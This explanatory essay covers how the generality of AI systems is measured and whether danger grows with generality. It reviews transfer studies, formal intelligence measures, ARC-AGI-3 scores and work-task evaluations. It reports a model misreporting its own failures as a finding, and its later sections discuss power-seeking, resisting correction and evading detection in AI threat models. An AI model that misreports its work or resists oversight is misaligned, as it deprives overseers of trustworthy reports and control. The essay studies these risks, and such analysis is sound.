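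Other experiments disagree about which subjects help each other:

- In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training raised average puzzle scores from 9% to as much as 24% but made models worse at programming.
- *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that mathematics training left programming and science almost unchanged. The largest models got worse at a type of logic puzzle.
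- *Reasoning Gym* (2025) reports that practising games improved algebra by 21.8%, although the models hardly got better at the games.
- According to *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved other skills better than training a model to imitate worked solutions, but gains outside mathematics were small.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for these conflicts. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse. Whether training in one subject improves performance in another must therefore depend on the model as well as on the subjects.

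The researchers compared the strategies Qwen used before and after training, with 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. On one programming question, the original model tried three approaches, and the trained model used one of them in all 16 attempts. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's attempts at that question, though it might have appeared with more attempts.

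Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning largely changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. Performance on another task then rises or falls depending on whether training made the strategies needed for that task more or less common. This is close to Thomson's picture of tests that draw on overlapping sets of processes. It also explains why the trained models often solved more mathematics problems on the first try but fewer when they had 1,024 tries. They relied more on their best strategies and tried fewer unusual ones.

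### Closer to the contingent world

The evidence rules out both worlds in their pure forms. Skills aren't entirely separate, because training in one subject often improves others. But the gains are uneven, sometimes negative, and usually much smaller than those from direct training, so there must be more than one ability to improve. The contingent world better describes the skills that developers now add through reinforcement learning.

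The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, looks more like the deep world, because one method produces a very broad range of abilities. But web text covers almost every subject, so the model could instead be learning thousands of separate skills. None of these experiments varied the first stage, so they can't show which explanation is right. They also used models with at most 14 billion parameters and fairly short training, and larger models might transfer more of what they learn.

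Progress would not necessarily slow in a contingent world. Epoch AI expects that developers could keep improving models across the board for as long as they can afford the data and computing power, but that every gain on every benchmark "must be paid for". The resulting models might have very broad abilities without a single ability underlying them.

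## How to measure the generality of a single system

Anyone who wants to measure the generality of one model, instead of looking for a common factor across many, first has to choose which tasks to count. Suppose a model can do everything in a lawyer's working week and nothing in a plumber's. The same model will score 100% on a list of legal tasks, 50% on an equal mix of legal and plumbing tasks, and 2% on a list with one legal task for every 49 plumbing tasks.

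Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) make this choice openly in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and biology. They deliberately leave out government and real estate, and they criticise other benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Both ways of choosing fields are defensible, but they could rank different models first.

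### Every possible task

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid the choice by including every environment that a computer program could generate. An agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of its results in all of them:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *V* is the agent's average total reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. An agent that does well in simple environments and badly in complicated ones can therefore still score high.

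Nobody can calculate this sum, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. The program's length also depends on the programming language. If an environment's shortest program is 10 bits longer in one language than in another, the environment gets about a thousandth as much weight in the first language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a suitably contrived language can put almost any agent near the top or bottom of the scale, so choosing the language raises the same problem as choosing the tasks.

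Giving every environment the same weight would not help. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. For example, an agent sees a black square, a white one and another black one, and has to predict the fourth. If all sequences are equally likely, the fourth square is black half the time, so no rule does better than a coin toss. One method can beat another on average only if some problems are more common or more important than others.

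These theorems show that a system can be general only relative to some range of tasks. Critics use them to argue that no system can be general, but that objection doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's sum, because the sum gives regular environments more weight than irregular ones, and the real world is also far more regular than a random sequence.

In a public argument with another leading AI researcher in December 2025, Yann LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is highly specialised. Part of his case was a counting argument about vision, which a small picture can illustrate. A grid of 10 by 10 black or white squares can show 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, or about 10³⁰. There are about 2 to the power of 10³⁰ ways to sort those pictures into two groups, and each way is a different task. If 10¹⁶ bits are enough to describe a brain completely, there are at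 most 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ different brains, so brains can perform almost none of these tasks.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people had invented chess and aeroplanes. LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about vocabulary, and that an ability in principle means little if using it would be hopelessly inefficient.

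LeCun's count shows that humans are not universal, but it is weak evidence of how specialised they are at tasks anyone might want done. Nearly all possible ways to sort those pictures follow no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise a list. Hassabis's reply, by contrast, sets the bar too low to distinguish a brilliant learner from a very slow one.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes that we stop asking whether a model is intelligent and define generality as its average performance over a stated distribution of tasks. This definition doesn't settle which tasks to include, but an evaluator who uses it has to name them.

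### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

LeCun's point about efficiency is central to the measure that Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Instead of skill itself, Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system gains new skills. Leaving out some detail, a system's score on a task it has learned is

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

and its overall score is an average over a chosen range of tasks. The top line is large if the task differs a lot from anything the system has met before. Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 10 games and the other after 1,000. If they started with the same slight knowledge of cards, the first learned almost 100 times as efficiently.

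Chollet's full formula also relies on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. The ARC-AGI tests are a practical substitute. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

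AI systems have now largely mastered the second version. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and that four teams passed 85%. But teams built these systems for the competition, so a high score on this test of general learning doesn't show that a system could do anything else.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the third version, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan. According to The Decoder, people solved all 135 games, while the best model at the launch in March 2026 scored 0.37%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a top score of 0.43% among the models it covered. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7%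 in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another.

That looks like a threshold in performance, and ARC Prize calls it a "step-function change", but the scoring makes such a jump more likely. A model's score on a level depends on the square of its efficiency compared with people. A model that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% of the credit, one that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that matches the person gets 100%. The model also has to explore, understand, choose a goal and plan, so its score can stay near zero until the weakest of these skills is good enough.

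The score depends almost as much on the set-up as on the model. In the standard set-up, a model can keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The other set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that these two features tripled the score of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize tested Astra in both set-ups and varied how much it reasoned before acting. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the other. A person who had to play while forgetting everything except a page of notes would probably do worse too, so it isn't obvious which set-up is fairer.

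With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Roughly 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median among those who completed it. This leaves out everyone who gave up, which makes Astra's result more impressive. But the number of actions measures only the experience a player gains during the game. Chollet's formula also includes prior knowledge, and nobody knows how much Astra's training had already taught it about games like these. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

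Models have also begun to learn better over longer periods. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou found that Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 were the first models to get substantially better at a board game over ten playthroughs.

### Success against difficulty

An average score doesn't show which tasks a system fails, even when the tasks are well chosen. Dhar and colleagues point out that two models can have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues designed their measure to tell such models apart.

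Give every task a difficulty *h*, and let *ψ(h)* be the share of tasks of that difficulty that the agent solves. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ *ψ(h)* d*h*

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has a capability of 5. So does an agent that solves half of all tasks up to difficulty 10. To separate them, the researchers calculate a second quantity, which gives successes on harder tasks more weight:

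*M* = ∫ *h* × *ψ(h)* d*h*

For a given capability, *M* is smallest when the agent's successes are all on the easiest tasks, with no gaps. In that case *M* is the integral of *h* from 0 to Ψ, which is Ψ²/2. The difference 2*M* − Ψ² is therefore zero for a perfectly general agent and positive for any other. Its square root has the same units as difficulty, and the researchers call it the spread:

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)

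Generality is 1/*S*. The table compares three agents with the same capability.

| Agent | Ψ | *M* | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half of all tasks up to difficulty 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Fails up to difficulty 5, solves everything from 5 to 10 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

For the agent in the second row, *M* is half of 10²/2, or 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25), or 5.

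When success starts at 100% and never rises with difficulty, the formula can be read as if the agent handles each kind of task up to some level and no further. Capability is then the average of those levels, and spread is their standard deviation. If the agent in the second row can do all verbal tasks up to difficulty 10 but no spatial ones, its levels are 10 and 0. Its capability is 5, and its spread is also 5 because each level is 5 away from the average. Spread therefore summarises how uneven a capability profile is, even if the evaluator doesn't know what the separate abilities are.

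The agent in the second row might be a specialist, or it might be able to do every kind of task but succeed only half the time. Its curve would look the same either way. Running each task several times would distinguish the two cases. A specialist would always solve some tasks and always fail others, as GPT-5 did on most of METR's tasks between 90 minutes and three hours.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to letter series, in which the test-taker continues a sequence such as A, C, E, G. Two simple programs that look for regular steps through the alphabet did very well, but were less general than most of the 48 people tested. The programs solved some hard series with regular steps and failed easy series with other patterns.

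Individuals can also score high on this measure even if their group shows hardly any common factor. When 496 people each tried 23 mazes, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance. Yet some people were very general, solving nearly all the mazes up to some difficulty and few beyond it. About 13% did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones.

### The choice of difficulty scale

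This measure replaces an awkward choice of tasks with an awkward choice of difficulty scale. Suppose an evaluator rates the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person. Model X can do verbal tasks of up to 1 minute and spatial tasks of up to 4. Model Y can do verbal tasks of up to 60 minutes and spatial tasks of up to 90.

Measured in minutes, model X has a spread of 1.5 and model Y a spread of 15, so X is ten times as general. But METR counts progress in doublings. X's scores range from one to four minutes, which is two doublings and gives a spread of 1. Y's range from 60 to 90 minutes, which is only about 0.6 doublings and gives a spread of about 0.3, so Y is more than three times as general as X. Neither scale is wrong, but only an agent that scores the same on every task has the same generality on both, because its spread is zero either way.

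The definition of difficulty can matter even more. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. On one scale, a flower was difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to another species. On the other, it was difficult if a decision tree needed many tests to classify it. The most general program was different on each scale. More capable programs tended to be less general on the first scale and slightly more general on the second.

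The problem is worse when the comparison includes both people and AI. Most people find the early ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have struggled with the puzzles but beaten chance on the science questions. A scale based on what one group finds hard will make the other group look erratic.

An evaluator also needs tasks from the whole range of difficulty. Most tests leave out trivial tasks, because everyone solves them, and impossible ones, because no one does. Trivial tasks are essential for measuring generality, because failures on them are the clearest sign of a gap in a system's abilities.

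### Measures based on human abilities

Another approach starts from a list of human abilities and tests a model on each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and scores a model out of 10 on each. A total of 100 would mean the model matches a well-educated adult. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5 scored 57.

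| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 had reached the top mark in two abilities and had not improved on GPT-4 in three. Its total score was about twice GPT-4's, but its abilities were no more even, since the standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 to 3.1. The comparison of evenness is rough, because a 4 in vision and a 4 in working memory may not be equally hard to reach. Adding the scores also means that strength in mathematics can make up for a complete inability to store memories. The ten abilities are weighted equally by convention, not because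 anyone has shown that they matter equally.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, also lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. It proposes giving models and a representative sample of adults the same tasks, then showing where each model falls within the human range on each faculty. This avoids combining the results into a single score, and it compares models with real people instead of an imagined well-educated adult. But good tests didn't yet exist for about half of the faculties, including learning and social cognition, and Google DeepMind offered prizes for new tests.

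The two lists are the same length, but only Hendrycks and colleagues list speed as a separate ability, and only Google DeepMind lists social cognition as one. A model that is fast but poor at social cognition would look better on the Hendrycks list. Both groups also assume that the abilities that are distinct in people are the right ones to test in a machine.

ADeLe, a method that Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced in 2025, first rates questions on 18 scales for what they demand, such as reasoning, attention or knowledge of a particular field. Each scale has levels from 0 to 5. The researchers used a language model to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. A model's ability on a scale is then roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. This gives evaluators a separate difficulty curve for each ability, instead of combining every kind of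 difficulty into one number.

The ratings can also expose faults in a benchmark. One test of reasoning about time contained hardly any easy or hard questions, so it couldn't show where a model's ability begins or ends. Researchers can also use a new question's demand profile to predict whether a model will answer it correctly, then check the result. These predictions were right nearly nine times in ten for some models. Few other measures of generality can have their usefulness tested so directly. However, the method depends on the rating model's judgment and, so far, mostly covers written questions with definite answers.

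Researchers can also infer the abilities from the scores. A statistical model from September 2026 extends the Epoch Capabilities Index from one ability to four, and includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, alongside the AI models. Each benchmark draws on the four abilities in different proportions. The researchers labelled each ability by looking at which benchmarks depended on it most. The labels are fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and older question-answering tests.

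The best AI models scored above every human group in scientific knowledge, between average adults and experts in fluid intelligence, and about the same as skilled generalists on long tasks. A profile of four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. This supports using a profile, especially when comparing AI systems with people.

The details are less secure. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six for each test-taker, and repeated runs produced different versions of the four abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a series tends to improve on the last. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently. People appeared to lead on the older question-answering tests, but nobody had given most of those tests to a recent model. The forecast that AI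 would reach expert level in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 may also be too cautious, since Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 came only weeks later.

None of these measures specifies how uneven a model can be and still count as general. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. A model could meet that definition and still be useless at the remaining tasks. Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 almost AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it is still well behind people in some important parts of many tasks.

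### A tie on the index and a gap at work

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167, so a software company that relied on the overall index would have chosen the weaker model for its work.

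Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%.

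Every task scored at 65% would still need a person to find and fix the mistakes, so a 65% score doesn't mean that a model has done 65% of the job. In one experiment, Astra set a limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

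In November, Hong (2026) tested newer versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the work tasks. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task.

The gap suggests that the index leaves out something that matters for this work, perhaps judgment about what is important or a tendency to revise a first attempt. But the average is imprecise because there are only 11 tasks, so a 50-point change on one of them moves it by 4.5 points. The tasks also all come from one research organisation, so the result shows that Fable is better at Epoch AI's work but doesn't show that it is the more general model.

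The choice of tasks also affects the trend. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time. If evaluators keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average can stay low while models take over more of the work.

Scores are lower on paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent's work on a real project, such as architecture, animation or data analysis, is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best rate has risen from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. This rate can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's 65%, because the index gives no credit for a project that is mostly right.

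### What a good report on generality should contain

A useful report would begin with the range of tasks, who chose them and why, and which important kinds of task are missing. It would then plot success against difficulty separately for each ability. The tasks should run from trivial to currently impossible. The evaluator should also repeat the main comparisons on a second reasonable scale of difficulty and report any change in how the models rank.

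The model should attempt each task several times, so that readers can tell an ability it lacks from one it uses unreliably. The evaluation report should also give the uncertainty in every score and describe the people in any human comparison. "Humans score 100%" could mean that every person solved every task or that at least one person solved each task.

The evaluator should report the tools, memory, reasoning time and budget that the model had. A fair one-line summary of GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 would be that it scored 99.9% on games with fixed rules, at high reasoning effort, with its reasoning preserved between turns, at a cost of about $19,000. "Astra scores 99.9% on a test of general intelligence" omits most of what a reader needs to interpret the score.

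Developers should disclose whether they have trained a model on tasks similar to those in the test, and outside evaluators should keep some tasks secret. The most informative addition would be a set of unfamiliar tasks that the model can practise, with its results reported after the first, tenth and hundredth attempt, because two models with identical profiles today could differ greatly in how quickly they improve at the tasks they do badly.

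An overall score can still help track progress over time, as long as the profile appears next to it. For safety, the lowest and highest points of the profile may matter more than the average. A model with a middling overall score could be far better than people at one dangerous skill, or lack an ability that a safeguard depends on.

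## Does danger grow with generality?

Forgery takes little more than a steady hand, but seizing control of a company requires understanding finance, law and people, planning far ahead, and keeping rivals from noticing. A serious weakness in any of these can ruin the attempt.

Harms from AI differ in how many abilities they require. Writing fake reviews or finding a flaw in a program takes mainly one strong ability. Loss of control takes many, because a system that resisted correction would have to predict what people will do, obtain money or computers, avoid detection, and keep this up for a long time. It would need all of these abilities, and the weakest would limit how far it could get.

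Whether generality makes a system more dangerous therefore depends on the harm. The table compares three invented systems, each rated from 0 to 10 on four abilities.

| System | Levels | Average | Harm that needs an 8 in any one ability | Harm that needs a 4 in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 10, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | Possible | Impossible |
| Weak generalist | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | Impossible | Possible |
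| Strong generalist | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | Possible | Possible |

If a system's average capability stays the same, spreading it more evenly across abilities makes harms that require one strong ability harder to cause, and harms that require many abilities easier. In practice, developers usually raise the average too, which makes both kinds of harm easier to cause.

### Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking

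The best-known step-by-step argument about loss of control comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It has six premises about the years up to 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

1. Developers can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power (65%).
2. They have strong reasons to build them (80%).
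3. It is much harder to make such systems safe from unwanted power-seeking than to make unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power against people's wishes and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power to AI (40%).
6. This outcome destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

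Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

The first premise sets three conditions for an AI system. It must have advanced capability, which means outperforming the best people at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking, strategy or persuasion. It must also plan, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. Finally, it must have strategic awareness, which means its model is good enough for it to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or if people tried to switch it off.

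Carlsmith deliberately doesn't require AGI, and a single set of powerful skills can meet the capability condition. Strategic awareness, however, requires some breadth. A Go program plans extremely well, but its model of the world contains only a board and stones, so it can't plan to stop anyone from switching it off. A system that could do so would need some knowledge of computers, companies and people, but it could have that breadth of knowledge without being skilled at many tasks.

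The second premise depends on what customers want. Specialised products are often better at their one job, as a good torch is better than the light on a phone. But a factory with flexible robots needn't replace them whenever its product changes, and one assistant is easier to work with than separate ones for email, travel and research. For some jobs, such as running a company, there may also be too little data to train a specialist directly, so developers might have to train a general system first.

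The third and fourth premises depend mainly on a system's planning and objectives. Power helps with almost any objective, so a planner with slightly wrong objectives may have a reason to seek it. Having fewer skills reduces this risk only indirectly, by making a system easier for people to predict and correct.

Breadth of skill matters most in the fifth premise. Carlsmith argues that a planner skilled in one kind of science, but not in hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, would be much less dangerous and might be just as useful for curing cancer. As an illustration, if building only such specialists cut the probability of the fifth premise from 40% to 10%, the total would fall from about 5% to 1.3%. Carlsmith warns, however, that a specialist could still be very dangerous if its one skill were copying itself onto other computers or operating weapons. Several specialists working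 together could also behave like one general system.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives generality a more central place in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy (acting without much supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). A chess program, for example, can play very well without supervision but cannot do anything else, while a chat assistant may know a great deal about many subjects but wait for instructions.

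Aguirre's main reason for including generality is predictability. Nobody can foresee every move of a top chess program, but everyone knows it will play chess. With a general-purpose model, people may not even foresee which subjects it can handle or what kinds of action it will take. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 largely to predict text, and it gained abilities its developers had neither planned nor expected. Safety testers therefore can't list everything a general model might do.

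In *At the threshold*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre described the combination of all three properties as unique to humans. That claim is harder to defend now that models can work alone on software tasks that would take a person many hours. Aguirre also noted that an improvement in one ability usually comes with improvements in others. If so, developers may find it hard to raise intelligence while limiting generality.

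The argument from predictability is convincing, but it doesn't show that danger comes only from systems that combine all three properties. Aguirre's own list of dangers includes mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies. Both could result from broad, capable systems that always obeyed their owners.

### A general system without goals

To find out whether generality or agency causes the danger, we can imagine a system with only one of them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a general system without goals, called Scientist AI. The paper argues that loss of control requires intelligence, goals and the means to act, so removing any one of these should prevent most of the risk. It does not list generality as a requirement, although it mentions narrow training as a way to limit intelligence.

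Ordinary language models learn to imitate people, who have goals. Scientist AI would treat the same text as evidence. If someone has written "AI will never surpass humans", the training data would record only that this person wrote it. The system's central part, the Predictor, would separately estimate the probability that the claim is true.

Training would score the Predictor only on how well it explained a fixed set of data, never on what happened after people acted on its answers. A forecast that a bank will fail might lead customers to withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail, but this would not improve the Predictor's score.

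When people wanted the system to act, a separate program called a scaffold would propose an action and the Predictor would estimate its risk. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and the system installs the patch only if the risks are within limits that people have set. Otherwise it asks for human approval or does something safer.

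Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on this probability under certain assumptions:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

When all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they do in training, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

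They expect *R* to be tiny because a planned catastrophe would require many false risk estimates that are consistent with one another. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for its effects on the world.

The strength of the proof depends on these two expectations, and the paper argues for them without measuring either number. It also sets out requirements for converting ordinary text into suitable data but provides no finished method. An honest Predictor could still underestimate a danger that its data didn't reveal.

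Even a perfect Predictor could become part of an agent. A user could ask it what someone with a certain goal would do next, take that action, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2025 paper. They suggest using a second copy of the system to block dangerous requests, but say laws and treaties would also be necessary. The 2026 guarantee doesn't cover misuse or agents built around the Predictor.

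The table shows how breadth and agency combine.

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Only predicts** | A protein model, which people could misuse in one field | Scientist AI, which people could misuse in many fields or turn into an agent |
| **Plans and acts** | A self-driving car, which can cause accidents on the road | A general agent, which could cause many kinds of harm and might escape control |

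So agency seems to be what might make a capable system resist correction. Generality determines how much an agent could do, and how powerful an agent someone could make from a system without goals. Restricting a system to answering questions is not enough to remove agency because, as Carlsmith points out, a system that chooses its answers in order to bring something about is already a planner.

### Dangerous systems that do one thing

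Specialised biology and chemistry models can't hold a conversation or make plans, but some of the knowledge that helps people design medicines could also help them cause harm. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported that a model for designing medicines generated thousands of toxic molecules after they set it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. People would still need materials, equipment and skill to turn those molecules into a weapon, but the model completed one difficult step without general intelligence.

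Programs that find flaws in software don't need to be general either. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held a contest in which seven programs found, attacked and repaired flaws in software without human help. They came long before today's language models and could do little else. Defenders can use the same ability to repair their software, so the effect on safety depends partly on who finds a flaw first and how quickly users install the repair.

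Fraud or political manipulation, by contrast, might need little beyond the ability to persuade. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But a system that can argue well about many subjects must know a lot about language, people and the world. These results are therefore better evidence that one ability of a general system can be dangerous than that a narrow system can be.

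These cases show that narrow systems can be dangerous, but not that one could cause loss of control, because in each case people choose the goal and do most of the remaining work. The harms of a narrow system are also easier to anticipate than those of a general one. For example, a government worried about a biology model knows which experts to consult and which data to protect.

### Do hazardous abilities follow general capability?

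If hazardous abilities rise with general capability, an overall score could give some warning of all of them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety tests with general capability in models that are now long outdated. It scored each model by the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks. This component explained 71% of the variance among 26 chat models, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.68.

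They then correlated the models' ranks on this score with their ranks on each safety test. Two tests of how much people prefer a model's answers, which developers often treat as measures of alignment, correlated with capability at 0.79 and 0.62. These tests were therefore almost as closely related to ordinary benchmarks as those benchmarks were to one another. The paper's title refers to the risk that developers will present general progress as progress in safety. More capable models also scored higher on a test of knowledge relevant to weapons, which made them less safe.

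The models ranged from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred billion, and a range that wide inflates correlations. Answering questions about a dangerous subject is also much easier than carrying out a dangerous project.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not specifically trained Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws, and attributed the model's skill at this to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The Institute's result shows only that hacking improved while almost everything else did too. Anthropic's report is more direct evidence that general progress can produce a hazardous ability nobody aimed for, although it comes from the developer and concerns one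 skill closely related to programming.

A stronger correlation between abilities makes a harm that needs all of them more likely and a harm that needs any one of them less likely. Suppose a new model has a 60% chance of being good enough at each of five abilities. If the abilities are independent, the chance that it has at least one is 99%, and the chance that it has all five is 8%. If a common factor makes them always rise together, both chances are 60%, so a harm that needs all five becomes almost eight times as likely.

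Risk also depends on safeguards. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of Anthropic's four risk ratings had worsened since its previous report, though neither was above "low". One was for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that people didn't intend. The other, for known chemical and biological weapons, worsened because Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifier meant to catch dangerous requests, a gap that no test of the model's abilities would have revealed.

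### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's rating for misalignment covers models up to July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but because of the models' limited capabilities much more than safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

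The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic's own case also depends partly on its models' limited ability, since the first claim in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation the report lists is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

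An AI system that is safe only because it lacks an ability stops being safe once it gains that ability. If a harm requires many abilities, a single weakness could be keeping the risk low, and general progress might remove that weakness without anyone intending it. In that case, evaluators would learn more by tracking the weakest necessary ability than by tracking an overall capability index.

METR's judgement doesn't show that greater generality would cause greater danger. The models might have lacked one important ability, or been too weak at everything that mattered. In the second case, higher capability would raise the risk even if the models' abilities remained just as uneven.

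### What laws and company rules attach to

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that refer to generality directly. It has special rules for general-purpose models, which it defines as those that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition contains no number, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rule of thumb that a model usually counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, even if its training exceeded that amount.

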